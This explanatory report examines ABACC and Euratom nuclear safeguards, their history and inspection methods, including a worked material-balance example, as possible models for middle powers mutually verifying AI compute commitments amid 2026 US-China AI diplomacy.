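# ABACC and Euratom as models for verifying AI commitments between states

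## What is a regional verification agency, and why consider one for AI?

A regional verification agency is a permanent body that a small group of states sets up to inspect their facilities and check that each state keeps a commitment. Two bodies do this for nuclear material. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), created in 1991, sends Brazilian inspectors into Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors into Brazilian ones. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers the European Union, and its inspectors work for the European Commission, the Union's executive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which operates worldwide, also inspects in both regions.

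Governments have recently begun to discuss limits on artificial intelligence, but an agreement between states does little if nobody can check compliance. The United States and China could use their large intelligence services to do this, but most other states have nothing comparable. Middle powers, defined here as states with significant technical and diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, might instead check one another, as Brazil and Argentina do with their nuclear materials. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for this, so the arguments for and against it have to be inferred from the history of nuclear verification and from general research on AI treaties.

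### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection by which an agency checks that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. They concentrate on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both elements are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. But civil nuclear power needs the same materials and machines. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can, once rearranged, enrich it for weapons, and every uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium as a by-product. Inspectors therefore have to keep accounts of the material as well as look for forbidden objects.

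The state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators divide their sites into "material balance areas", zones in which they can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. They record every transfer and periodically take a physical inventory. The difference between the books and the inventory is the "material unaccounted for". In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, so its books show 105 kg. If the inventory comes to 104.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. That need not mean theft, because no measurement is exact. Under the procedure in the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022 edition), the operator, the state or regional authority and the IAEA each test the difference against its estimated uncertainty. A difference of 0.4 kg would be unremarkable if the uncertainty were 0.3 kg, but would need an explanation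 if it were 0.05 kg.

Inspectors then check the accounts on site, and much of this work is simple. Baker lists counting items, looking at them, using tape measures and tipping cans to test their weight. To detect subtler cheating, such as dummy items or small amounts missing from many cans, inspectors use radiation detectors and weight sensors and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they rely on cameras and tamper-indicating seals. They also compare the building with the floor plan the state submitted, and they choose some items and dates at random so that the operator cannot prepare.

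Even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. Baker gives the example of Syria, which bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006 and told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA described the discrepancy in its report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

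If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol (an optional agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access), the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It calls this the broader conclusion. To reach it, the IAEA must have found no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. For a state without the protocol, the IAEA's conclusion covers only declared material.

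The distinction arose because the older system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker recounts these failures and notes that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the rules. Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger version, but this is limited evidence, since only a few known attempts at serious violation have tested such systems.

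### The significant quantity

No agency can track every gram, so the IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. Inspections must be thorough enough for the IAEA to conclude that nobody has removed one significant quantity over an accounting period, whether all at once or in small amounts.

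Inspectors also need to check plutonium metal far more often than low enriched uranium, because a state could turn it into bomb components sooner. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else in place would need 7 to 10 days to make finished components from plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months if the plutonium were still inside spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it started from low enriched uranium.

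The IAEA's unit for nuclear material, the "significant quantity", is partly a matter of policy. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a weapon, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so its member states treat any change as a political question. If a state can make a bomb from less than 8 kg, the system arguably has a gap, and lack of money is one reason it remains. Anyone who drafts a limit on AI will need a comparable unit and will probably face the same pressure over where to set it.

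### Four ways of checking a state

States can use their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence to verify agreements. Arms controllers call these national technical means, and the first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them alone for verification. Satellites require no visits and little cooperation from the other side, which is partly why, in Baker's account, states have readily accepted them. But the state that owns the satellites controls the information they collect. Its intelligence agencies may share some of it with other states or inspectors, though no arms control treaty requires them to, and Baker describes the sharing as voluntary, informal and inconsistent.

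Inspection by the other party goes further. Under several later treaties, the two superpowers declared the numbers, types and locations of their missiles and then visited each other's bases, up to an agreed quota. They also stationed 30 monitors beside missile assembly plants on each other's territory to check what came out of the gates without going inside. This method gives both governments first-hand information and suits a pair of states, but it becomes clumsy in a larger group. If ten states each inspected the other nine, they would need ninety separate sets of visits.

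A regional verification agency is a single body, with one set of rules and one staff, that a group of states sets up to carry out inspections for all of them. Like direct inspection by the other party, it is a form of mutual verification, in which the states bound by a commitment check one another. Members do not need satellites to learn what is in a neighbour's declared plant, but they must trust a body that the neighbour helps run.

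States outside the region can also rely on the findings of a worldwide body such as the IAEA, but creating one takes far more governments. It is also less independent of the great powers than it may seem, because it finds undeclared sites using its own limited information and tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it. A regional agency would have the same problem and fewer governments to ask for tips, which is a serious concern for any group of middle powers hoping to do without American or Chinese intelligence.

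States often combine these methods. The IAEA's rules provide for regional accounting systems alongside national ones, and the technical capability of such a system is one of the six factors the IAEA considers when planning how to inspect a state.

### AI compute and compute commitments

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the calculation done on them. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers measure the size of a training run, the process that produces a model, by the total FLOP it uses. For example, ten thousand chips each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

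A compute commitment is a state's promise about its AI computing hardware or how that hardware is used. The state might promise to declare every large data centre on its territory, or to keep training runs below a set number of FLOP. Baker imagines a few leading countries agreeing that any training run with certain high-risk features, such as compute above a high threshold, would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor.

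Researchers on verification tend to start with chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to see. Someone can copy a trained model as a file, and an engineer can memorise a better algorithm. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and large-scale training needs thousands of them together. Baker confines his study to training on large numbers of specialised chips because verification there looks relatively tractable and increasingly important. He sees similarities to the nuclear case, in that rules would have to bind companies as well as governments, protect secrets, withstand well-resourced cheats, and keep track of a nationwide stock of items with both harmless and dangerous uses.

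AI would be harder to verify than nuclear material in some ways. A hidden chip emits no radiation that inspectors could detect. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now, but better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed FLOP limit would cover less and less of the risk unless states kept lowering it. Data centre owners may also fear that inspectors will expose customers' data or their own software. Baker thinks that states could reduce these difficulties to a level they managed in the nuclear case, and his rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below the cost of nuclear safeguards. But his argument depends on privacy-preserving ways of checking chips that engineers had not yet developed when he wrote.

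### What states had agreed by early December 2026

Political interest in limits on AI grew quickly during 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by the middle of that month, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but it argued against relying on the two leaders to slow AI development.

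At the meeting, Washington and Beijing announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. Before the next round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

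The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same trip, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, a remark that Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported alongside Xi's call for cooperation.

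None of these reported undertakings limits AI compute or provides for inspectors. No other agreement in force between states seems to cap training runs or open data centres to foreign inspection, though an unpublished one could exist. The nearest thing in law is probably the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its duties for such models fall on companies, not states. The accord between the White House and six American technology companies also concerns firms, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

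Britain has done the most to put verification on the diplomatic agenda. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI compact in 2027, and the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists independent verification of AI development among his principles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that a person familiar with the plan told Politico that success would be a huge win for middle powers. It adds that Burnham needs the United States and China to agree, and that few people know what form the compact would take.

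### Knowledge of their own, or the wrong places?

A regional agency would give middle powers evidence they had gathered themselves. A government that now doubts a neighbour's account of its data centres has little evidence beyond what the neighbour publishes and what a larger ally decides to share. A second argument comes from Baker, who observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors and spread to every nuclear facility in a state, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers that states can extend quickly once the political will exists. A few middle powers could plausibly supply that first system while the United States and China are still discussing the issue, though this goes beyond Baker's own argument.

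One objection is that the United States and China, which lead in AI, would not be members. Baker notes that an agreement among some states prevents harm only if those outside it are cautious, technically behind, deterred or blocked in some other way. Middle powers would accept limits that did not apply to the states ahead of them. Their agency could report perfect compliance every year without covering the training runs that worry people most. It might also have less to inspect over time, since Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

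How useful inspectors in middle powers would be depends on the commitment's purpose. If the aim is to prevent dangerous frontier systems from appearing anywhere, most of the sites that matter would be outside their reach. They would have access to the relevant sites if members instead want to assure one another that none of them rents out its data centres to developers escaping limits elsewhere. The US government already takes the risk of such renting seriously. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

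## How did Brazil and Argentina come to inspect each other?

Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants in 1991. For more than two decades before that, both had refused to join the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and obliges every other member to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Both had also built plants that no foreign inspector could enter. More recently released documents and interviews with former officials suggest that neither government feared the other's nuclear programme very much, although historians used to describe the two countries as rivals stepping back from an arms race. If the newer account is right, ABACC is weaker evidence than it first appears that inspections can make enemies trust each other.

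### Two nuclear programmes and a dam

Argentina ran its first power reactor, at Atucha near Buenos Aires, on natural uranium. Brazil preferred reactors that need enriched uranium, and in 1975 it agreed with West Germany on eight nuclear power plants and the transfer of technology for the whole fuel cycle. India had tested a nuclear explosive the year before, and the United States and other exporters were tightening sales to states outside the NPT. President Jimmy Carter's administration pressed West Germany to withhold technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The administration also suspended uranium supplies for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru.

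Both governments responded by secretly developing the technology themselves. Argentina built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, near Bariloche. In Brazil, the army, navy and air force each set up their own laboratories from 1979. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) attributes this division more to competition for scarce budgets than to any strategic plan. Neither country had accepted a treaty that forbade this work.

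Meanwhile, a dispute over water was holding up nuclear cooperation that some officials in both countries already wanted. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border, and Argentina feared that it would reduce the flow to its own dam at Corpus. Jorge Cosentino, the director of Atucha, showed Brazilian visitors around the plant in 1973 and 1974 and argued that working together would convince other countries that both nuclear programmes were peaceful. Brazil's foreign minister put the case for cooperation to President Ernesto Geisel in a memorandum. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, Geisel wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had resolved "pending issues", including Itaipu.

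Argentina and Brazil tried and failed four times between 1967 and 1979 to draft a nuclear agreement, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015). The book is the transcript of a 2012 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where retired officials from both countries went through declassified documents with historians.

Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dispute on 19 October 1979 with an agreement on water levels that allowed both dams to go ahead. General João Figueiredo, who had become Brazil's president that year, had lived in Argentina as a child and made a settlement one of his first aims. In May 1980 he travelled to Buenos Aires, the first Brazilian head of state to do so since 1935, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with General Jorge Videla. It provided for technical exchanges but not inspections, and neither country promised to give up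 a possible path to nuclear weapons (Dunlap 2022, *ABACC to the future*).

### From the Falklands War to the enrichment plants

In April 1982 Argentina's military government occupied the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), and Britain fought to retake them. Brazil stayed officially neutral, but it took over Argentina's consular work in the United Kingdom, gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. The United States backed Britain despite a defence pact with the Latin American states. Brazilian and Argentine military planners began to worry more about powers from outside the continent than about each other. By 1984, Spektor writes, Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

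Defeat also brought down the Argentine dictatorship, and Raúl Alfonsín became the elected president in December 1983. Brazil's generals handed over power more gradually. In 1985 Congress chose a civilian, Tancredo Neves, who died before he could take office. His deputy, José Sarney, became president without a popular mandate and while the armed forces were still powerful. As a result, it was usually Alfonsín who pressed for more openness, and Sarney agreed to part of what he asked.

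Just before Alfonsín's inauguration, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu. Its government had told Figueiredo beforehand in a personal letter, but Brazilian officials were still surprised, and Brazil stepped up its own enrichment work. However, a diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires looked into Pilcaniyeu's electricity supply and concluded that it could not power the compressors needed for enrichment on a significant scale. This finding, which did not require entering the plant, gave Brazilian officials a reason not to panic.

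In 1985 Argentina, under President Alfonsín, proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Brazil, under President Sarney, declined, but agreed to a joint working group when the presidents met at Foz do Iguaçu that November. The presidents also issued a joint declaration committing both nuclear programmes to peaceful purposes. Alfonsín asked to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney right away, which his advisers understood as a sign that the old quarrel between the countries was over. The Brazilian military was more wary, and a month before the meeting its aircraft had twice left their planned routes to fly over Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

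In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Brazil told Argentina that the holes were for nuclear waste, which was a doubtful explanation. Adolfo Saracho, then in charge of nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, recalled that relations were so good at the time that his government asked for nothing more. Brazil kept denying the existence of a test site until 1990, when President Fernando Collor went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime on the site to show that the project was over.

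Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Before Brazil announced that September that it too could enrich uranium, Sarney sent Rubens Ricupero, a diplomat he trusted, to tell Alfonsín. Ricupero later compared the announcement to equalising in a football match, because it was easier to persuade reluctant Brazilian nuclear officials to accept limits once neither side was ahead. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November.

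The presidential tours made further secrecy harder to defend, though they verified little because the hosts decided what their guests saw. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had advised Sarney against returning Alfonsín's invitation because he correctly expected it to create pressure for more openness. Technical staff from the two countries were already meeting regularly, and their discussions developed into a common system of nuclear accounts.

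Collor and Carlos Menem, who succeeded Sarney and Alfonsín as presidents, took the final steps. Collor closed the armed forces' secret programme but kept the navy's nuclear-powered submarine project under civilian oversight. On 28 November 1990, again at Foz do Iguaçu, he and Menem announced a common nuclear policy and approved the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, the rules that ABACC now applies. The foreign ministers signed the agreement creating ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). The agreement came into force that December.

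### Three ways to inspect a neighbour

Officials and outsiders had by then suggested several versions of a mutual inspection system. Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, put forward the simplest in August 1977, when he visited Buenos Aires and Brasília. In a letter to Brazil's vice-president that September, Findley (1977) proposed that both countries renounce nuclear devices and open their facilities to each other. They could do this without signing the NPT or creating a new organisation. Each country's nuclear commission would keep its own controls, deal separately with the IAEA, and let the other country's experts in.

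Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea at once as the initiative of a private citizen, and the Carter administration was also sceptical. Argentine officials liked it because they thought it might ease international pressure on their programme, including from Canada, a major supplier that had toughened its terms after India's nuclear test. Patti and Mallea (2018), in *American seeds of ABACC*, argue that Findley's plan already contained the core ideas behind the agency. The resemblance is clear, but it is uncertain how far his plan influenced the people who negotiated ABACC, and Argentine officials had their own reasons to want mutual inspections.

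In 1974, while West Germany was negotiating its reactor sale, the West German diplomat Werner Ungerer suggested a more ambitious option, a regional body modelled on Euratom that he called SUDATOM. Brazil and Argentina would join first, and other South American states could follow. Ungerer hoped that a local inspectorate would cost less and would calm critics of nuclear exports to a country outside the NPT. He also imagined enrichment and reprocessing plants in several parts of the world, each serving its region under a regional inspectorate. Brazil was not persuaded, and in 1976 it accepted IAEA safeguards on the facilities in the German programme instead.

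Alfonsín's government revived the name SUDATOM in 1986, after a former Brazilian military minister said publicly that his country would have its first bomb by 1990. Argentina wanted to prevent this. It also hoped mutual inspections would allow both countries to fully accept the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. The Argentine plan left membership open to other Latin American states and did not specify whether inspections would be regular or occasional. Neither version of SUDATOM settled what would become of the two national nuclear commissions.

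The system the governments eventually built falls between these proposals. They wanted inspections to be more systematic than Findley's visits, but they did not want a single regional authority like Euratom. They wrote one set of rules for both countries and created a joint agency to apply them. They did not open membership to other countries. The national commissions survived, and they trained and supplied the inspectors. Luers describes the principle as "neighbour-watching-neighbour" in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*.

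### Why they put an agency in between

The experts who drafted the Common System expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country's plants. Marco Marzo, a safeguards specialist who later became ABACC's secretary, recalled that the experts were surprised when Collor and Menem said they wanted a separate organisation to run the system.

Brazil and Argentina chose a joint agency over inspections by their national commissions because of what would happen when an inspector found something wrong. Suppose a Brazilian inspector found more uranium missing from an Argentine plant than measurement error could explain. If the inspector worked for Brazil's nuclear commission, the report would amount to one government accusing another. Argentina's commission would have to defend its plant, and might be tempted to find a fault in a Brazilian one. An inspector working for a joint agency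 would report to staff from both countries, who could recheck the figures before the matter reached a foreign minister.

ABACC also served as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA. Brazilian officials distrusted international institutions and worried that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Bernardino Campos, a safeguards expert and former naval officer, compared the arrangement to cotton between two crystals, which keeps them from damaging each other. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* takes its title from this remark.

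Most of the evidence for how the decision came about is Marzo's recollection in an interview recorded in 2015. He has an interest in the agency's reputation, but his account is more believable because he was describing a decision that the presidents made and his colleagues had not expected. The arrangement's buffer, which keeps small problems from becoming diplomatic incidents, could also delay news of a serious one, and the inspectors depend on the two countries' nuclear sectors for their regular jobs. IAEA inspectors were initially doubtful, and Marzo recalled that it took about three years to convince them that ABACC could do proper technical verification.

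### Joining the treaties they had rejected

Brazil and Argentina objected to the NPT because it was unequal. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons, while everyone else accepted inspections and, in practice, often found it difficult to buy advanced nuclear technology. The two governments also claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which enthusiasts hoped to use for work such as digging canals. In 1984 the Brazilian diplomat Roberto Abdenur sounded out Argentina about jointly giving up this right. Argentina agreed, but Abdenur's ministry could not persuade the rest of the Brazilian government and had to withdraw the idea. Both countries finally gave up the right at Guadalajara, on the grounds that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a military one.

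ABACC let Brazil and Argentina prove their peaceful intentions without first signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they considered unfair. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA, which brought in international inspectors. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, took effect for Argentina in January 1994 and for Brazil that May. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998, seven years after the Guadalajara agreement that created ABACC.

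By then Brazil and Argentina had already accepted most of the inspections the NPT required, which probably made joining easier. Argentina's foreign ministry expected membership to win the confidence of other countries and improve access to technology. Many Brazilian officials saw no such benefit, and the decision to join remained controversial. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised it before a military audience during his successful presidential campaign in 2002.

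### Did the agency create the trust?

Dunlap writes that ABACC created the trust that Brazil and Argentina needed to join the treaties. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the ABACC directors he interviewed in 2014, described a different order, in which confidence developed first among engineers and technicians and then spread upwards to political leaders. The dates support her account. The agency opened eleven years after the first nuclear agreement, and by then the previous president of each country had toured the other's most sensitive plant.

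Brazil and Argentina may not have had much nuclear fear to overcome. Some earlier scholars, including João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, saw a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other and provoke more precautions. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) summarised the newer evidence as showing a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. Spektor, who helped organise the workshop, found that Brazilian leaders did not think Argentina's nuclear progress threatening enough to need a specific response.

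Some documents fit this picture less well. A secret study for Brazil's National Security Council warned in 1981 that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil, and a 1984 council document listed nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful use, among the aims of Brazil's secret nuclear programme. But Brazilian intelligence agents in Buenos Aires concluded in 1982 that Argentina was not then building a bomb. Brazilian officials seem to have watched Argentina closely and sometimes nervously, without believing they had to race it.

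This conclusion depends heavily on participants' memories. Mallea and colleagues warn that former officials tended to remember a smoother process than the documents show, partly because a success story helps both countries resist outside demands. Records of the Brazilian secret programme are also scarce. Both enrichment projects were small, and the historians leave open how Brazil would have reacted if Argentina had been able to enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

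An article in Nuclear Engineering International credits the inspections to the scientists and other experts who met regularly and designed the system that Menem and Collor adopted. Personal ties did help, because the heads of the two nuclear commissions who prepared the 1980 agreement already knew each other from the IAEA's board. But friendly scientists from the two countries had been visiting each other since at least 1973 and could not get an agreement until the generals settled the dispute over the dam.

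Democracy cannot explain the start of cooperation either, since two military rulers signed the 1980 agreement, but it better explains the inspections. Sarney and Alfonsín built goodwill, and officials at the Rio meeting doubted that Neves would have moved as quickly as Sarney. But Sarney depended on the military's tolerance and never accepted regular inspections. Brazil accepted them only under Collor, a directly elected president who was willing to confront the armed forces. Other things also changed in those years, including the end of the Cold War, so one case cannot isolate the effect of elections.

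Outside pressure probably best explains why the two governments wanted inspections at all. At first, American restrictions had the opposite effect and pushed both countries into secret enrichment. But the restrictions also gave them a shared grievance, and Spektor describes their cooperation as a shield against the international non-proliferation system. American diplomats later supported mutual inspections even if the two countries stayed outside the NPT, and the US government helped to pay for joint training. Economic crisis added to the pressure, as both countries were short of money and their finance ministries thought suspicion about the nuclear programmes was discouraging foreign investors.

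This suggests that ABACC mostly formalised trust that already existed between the two governments and used it to reassure everyone else. States that seriously feared each other would be asking much more of a new agency than Brazil and Argentina did.

Inspection still mattered after 1991 because Brazil and Argentina never fully trusted each other. Spektor concludes that their institutions have managed mutual suspicion without removing it. He cites a leaked American embassy cable from 2009, in which Argentine officials discussed what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed the capacity to make nuclear weapons. They thought this unlikely, but said Argentina would respond by showing off advanced peaceful technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Some in Argentina still value ABACC as their country's only way to see inside Brazil's nuclear programme.

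## How does ABACC carry out its inspections?

ABACC's inspectors are engineers and technicians with regular jobs in the nuclear industries of Argentina and Brazil. The agency recruits them for short missions in the other country. A small permanent staff plans the visits and judges the results.

### A small office and a list of inspectors

A four-member Commission governs ABACC. Argentina and Brazil each appoint two members, and those Dunlap listed in 2022 came from the foreign ministries and national nuclear authorities. The Commission supervises and sets guidelines for the Secretariat, which does the daily work from Rio de Janeiro. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*, the Secretariat has six Argentine officers, six Brazilian officers and eleven support staff. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary come from different countries and swap posts every year. Below them, pairs of officers, one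 from each country, handle planning, operations, accounting and technical support, so officers from both countries see the figures at each stage.

Each country nominates candidates for inspector, and the Commission appoints them. They are not on the permanent staff. In 2024 the list of inspectors had 100 names, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine, and the Secretariat called on 55 of them. Orpet Peixoto, then one of ABACC's two directors of planning and evaluation, told Dunlap in 2014 that inspectors act as Secretariat staff during missions.

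ABACC's inspectors apply the Common System, which covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries, so neither government can exempt a plant by calling it military. The Brazilian navy's enrichment plants at the Aramar centre, for example, are under ABACC safeguards.

### From declaration to conclusion

Long before ABACC checks the yearly stocktake at a Brazilian fuel factory, such as the one at Resende, Brazil has to tell it how the factory is laid out, what it processes and where its staff measure the uranium. ABACC's planners use this to decide what inspectors should check and where they should put cameras. Inspectors then compare the building with the description, and return from time to time because a new pipe or doorway could open a route that no camera covers. ABACC calls these visits design information verification and made 61 of them in 2024.

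The factory keeps accounts, and Brazil forwards them to ABACC. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes two main reports. One lists every change in the stock over a period such as a month, and the other gives the balance for a period such as a year. Both countries also give ABACC advance notice of international transfers. ABACC processed 579 accounting reports in 2024.

Argentine inspectors then travel to the factory, usually to work alongside IAEA inspectors. They compare the reports with the factory's records, looking for deliveries that appear in only one of them and weights that don't match. ABACC and the IAEA use the same audit software, which helps them examine the records together. ABACC carried out 95 such audits in 2024. An audit will find careless or contradictory paperwork, but it cannot detect a false figure that the operator has entered consistently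 in every document.

Inspectors have to examine the uranium itself. They pick containers from the factory's list, weigh them and hold portable detectors against them. The detectors measure radiation through the container wall, so inspectors can estimate the uranium's enrichment without opening the container. ABACC made 1,581 of these measurements in 2024. Inspectors also took 49 small samples of nuclear material for laboratories to analyse more exactly, and 56 environmental samples, which laboratories search for uranium particles. A particle more highly enriched than anything the plant had declared would need explaining, even if the accounts balanced.

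Taking samples at an enrichment plant is harder because the uranium is in a corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride. ABACC developed a method that traps the gas on alumina pellets, so inspectors can transport the sample as a solid. They first used it in a routine inspection in 2024, about two decades after ABACC began work on it.

Before leaving, inspectors put seals on containers and stores that should stay shut. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement instead of repeating it. Cameras watch places where sealing is impractical. In 2024 ABACC applied 1,265 seals and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. If a camera breaks, nobody can be sure what happened while it was off, so the equipment at four power stations signals to ABACC's headquarters whether it is working, and technicians can repair some faults before a gap develops. In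 August 2025, ABACC taught twelve Brazilian inspectors how to use the surveillance systems, including a new laser curtain, in Argentine plants (ABACC, 2025).

The samples may then cross the border too. ABACC cannot afford its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in Argentina and Brazil, and the inspected country need not analyse its own uranium. The arrangement works only if the laboratories get the same answers, which can be tested by sending several of them identical samples and comparing the results. Laboratories in ABACC's network took part in such an exercise, which experts reviewed at the IAEA in October 2025, according to ABACC (2025).

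Finally, the Secretariat combines the reports, audits, measurements and camera records to judge whether the country's declaration is complete and correct. For 2024 it found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments.

If inspectors find a discrepancy, the cause may be a typing error or a badly calibrated scale, and they can recheck the records or repeat the measurement. For a serious discrepancy, the Common System provides for a special inspection. A problem that remained would presumably go to the Commission, which supervises the Secretariat. Two of the Commission's four members would come from the country under suspicion, and no outsider would have a casting vote. It is hard to judge from ABACC's annual report how well this would work in a real crisis, because the report gives totals and an overall conclusion but does not describe individual discrepancies.

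### When does missing uranium matter?

The yearly stocktake produces a material balance, which compares the factory's books with the measured stock. The figures below are invented and count only the uranium-235 in low enriched uranium.

| | Uranium-235 (kg) | Typical measurement error (kg) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opening stock | 400 | 1 |
| Plus receipts | 2,000 | 4 |
| Minus shipments | 1,900 | 4 |
| Stock according to the books | 500 | 5.7 |
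| Measured closing stock | 494 | 1 |
| Gap | 6 | 5.8 |

Six kilograms are missing on paper, but each of the four measurements is slightly off, and the errors can partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1² + 4² + 4² + 1²), or about 5.8 kg. A gap of 6 kg is therefore about what measurement error alone would produce.

Inspectors must decide how large a gap justifies an alarm. Suppose they choose a level that honest errors would exceed only one year in twenty. If the errors follow a bell curve, this level is 1.645 × 5.8, or about 9.6 kg. A theft of 6 kg would then go unnoticed roughly three years out of four, while one of 19 kg would set off the alarm 95% of the time. This sensitivity is good enough for a factory of this size, because the significant quantity for low enriched uranium is much larger, at 75 kg of uranium-235.

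If the factory were ten times bigger with the same percentage errors, the typical error in the balance would rise to 58 kg and the alarm level to 96 kg. The balance would then miss the theft of a full significant quantity nearly two times out of three. More weighing would not necessarily help, because a scale that reads 0.2% too high makes the same error with every delivery. Accounting alone is therefore weakest at large plants, where a diversion could also be largest, so inspectors there depend more on seals, cameras and surprise inspections.

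### Visits without warning

A yearly stocktake can also miss material that passes through the factory between counts. The invented factory received 2,000 kg of uranium-235 during the year but held only about 500 kg when inspectors came to count it, because most of the deliveries had already left as finished fuel. If inspectors came only on the day of the stocktake, an operator could report false figures for the rest of the year with little risk of being caught.

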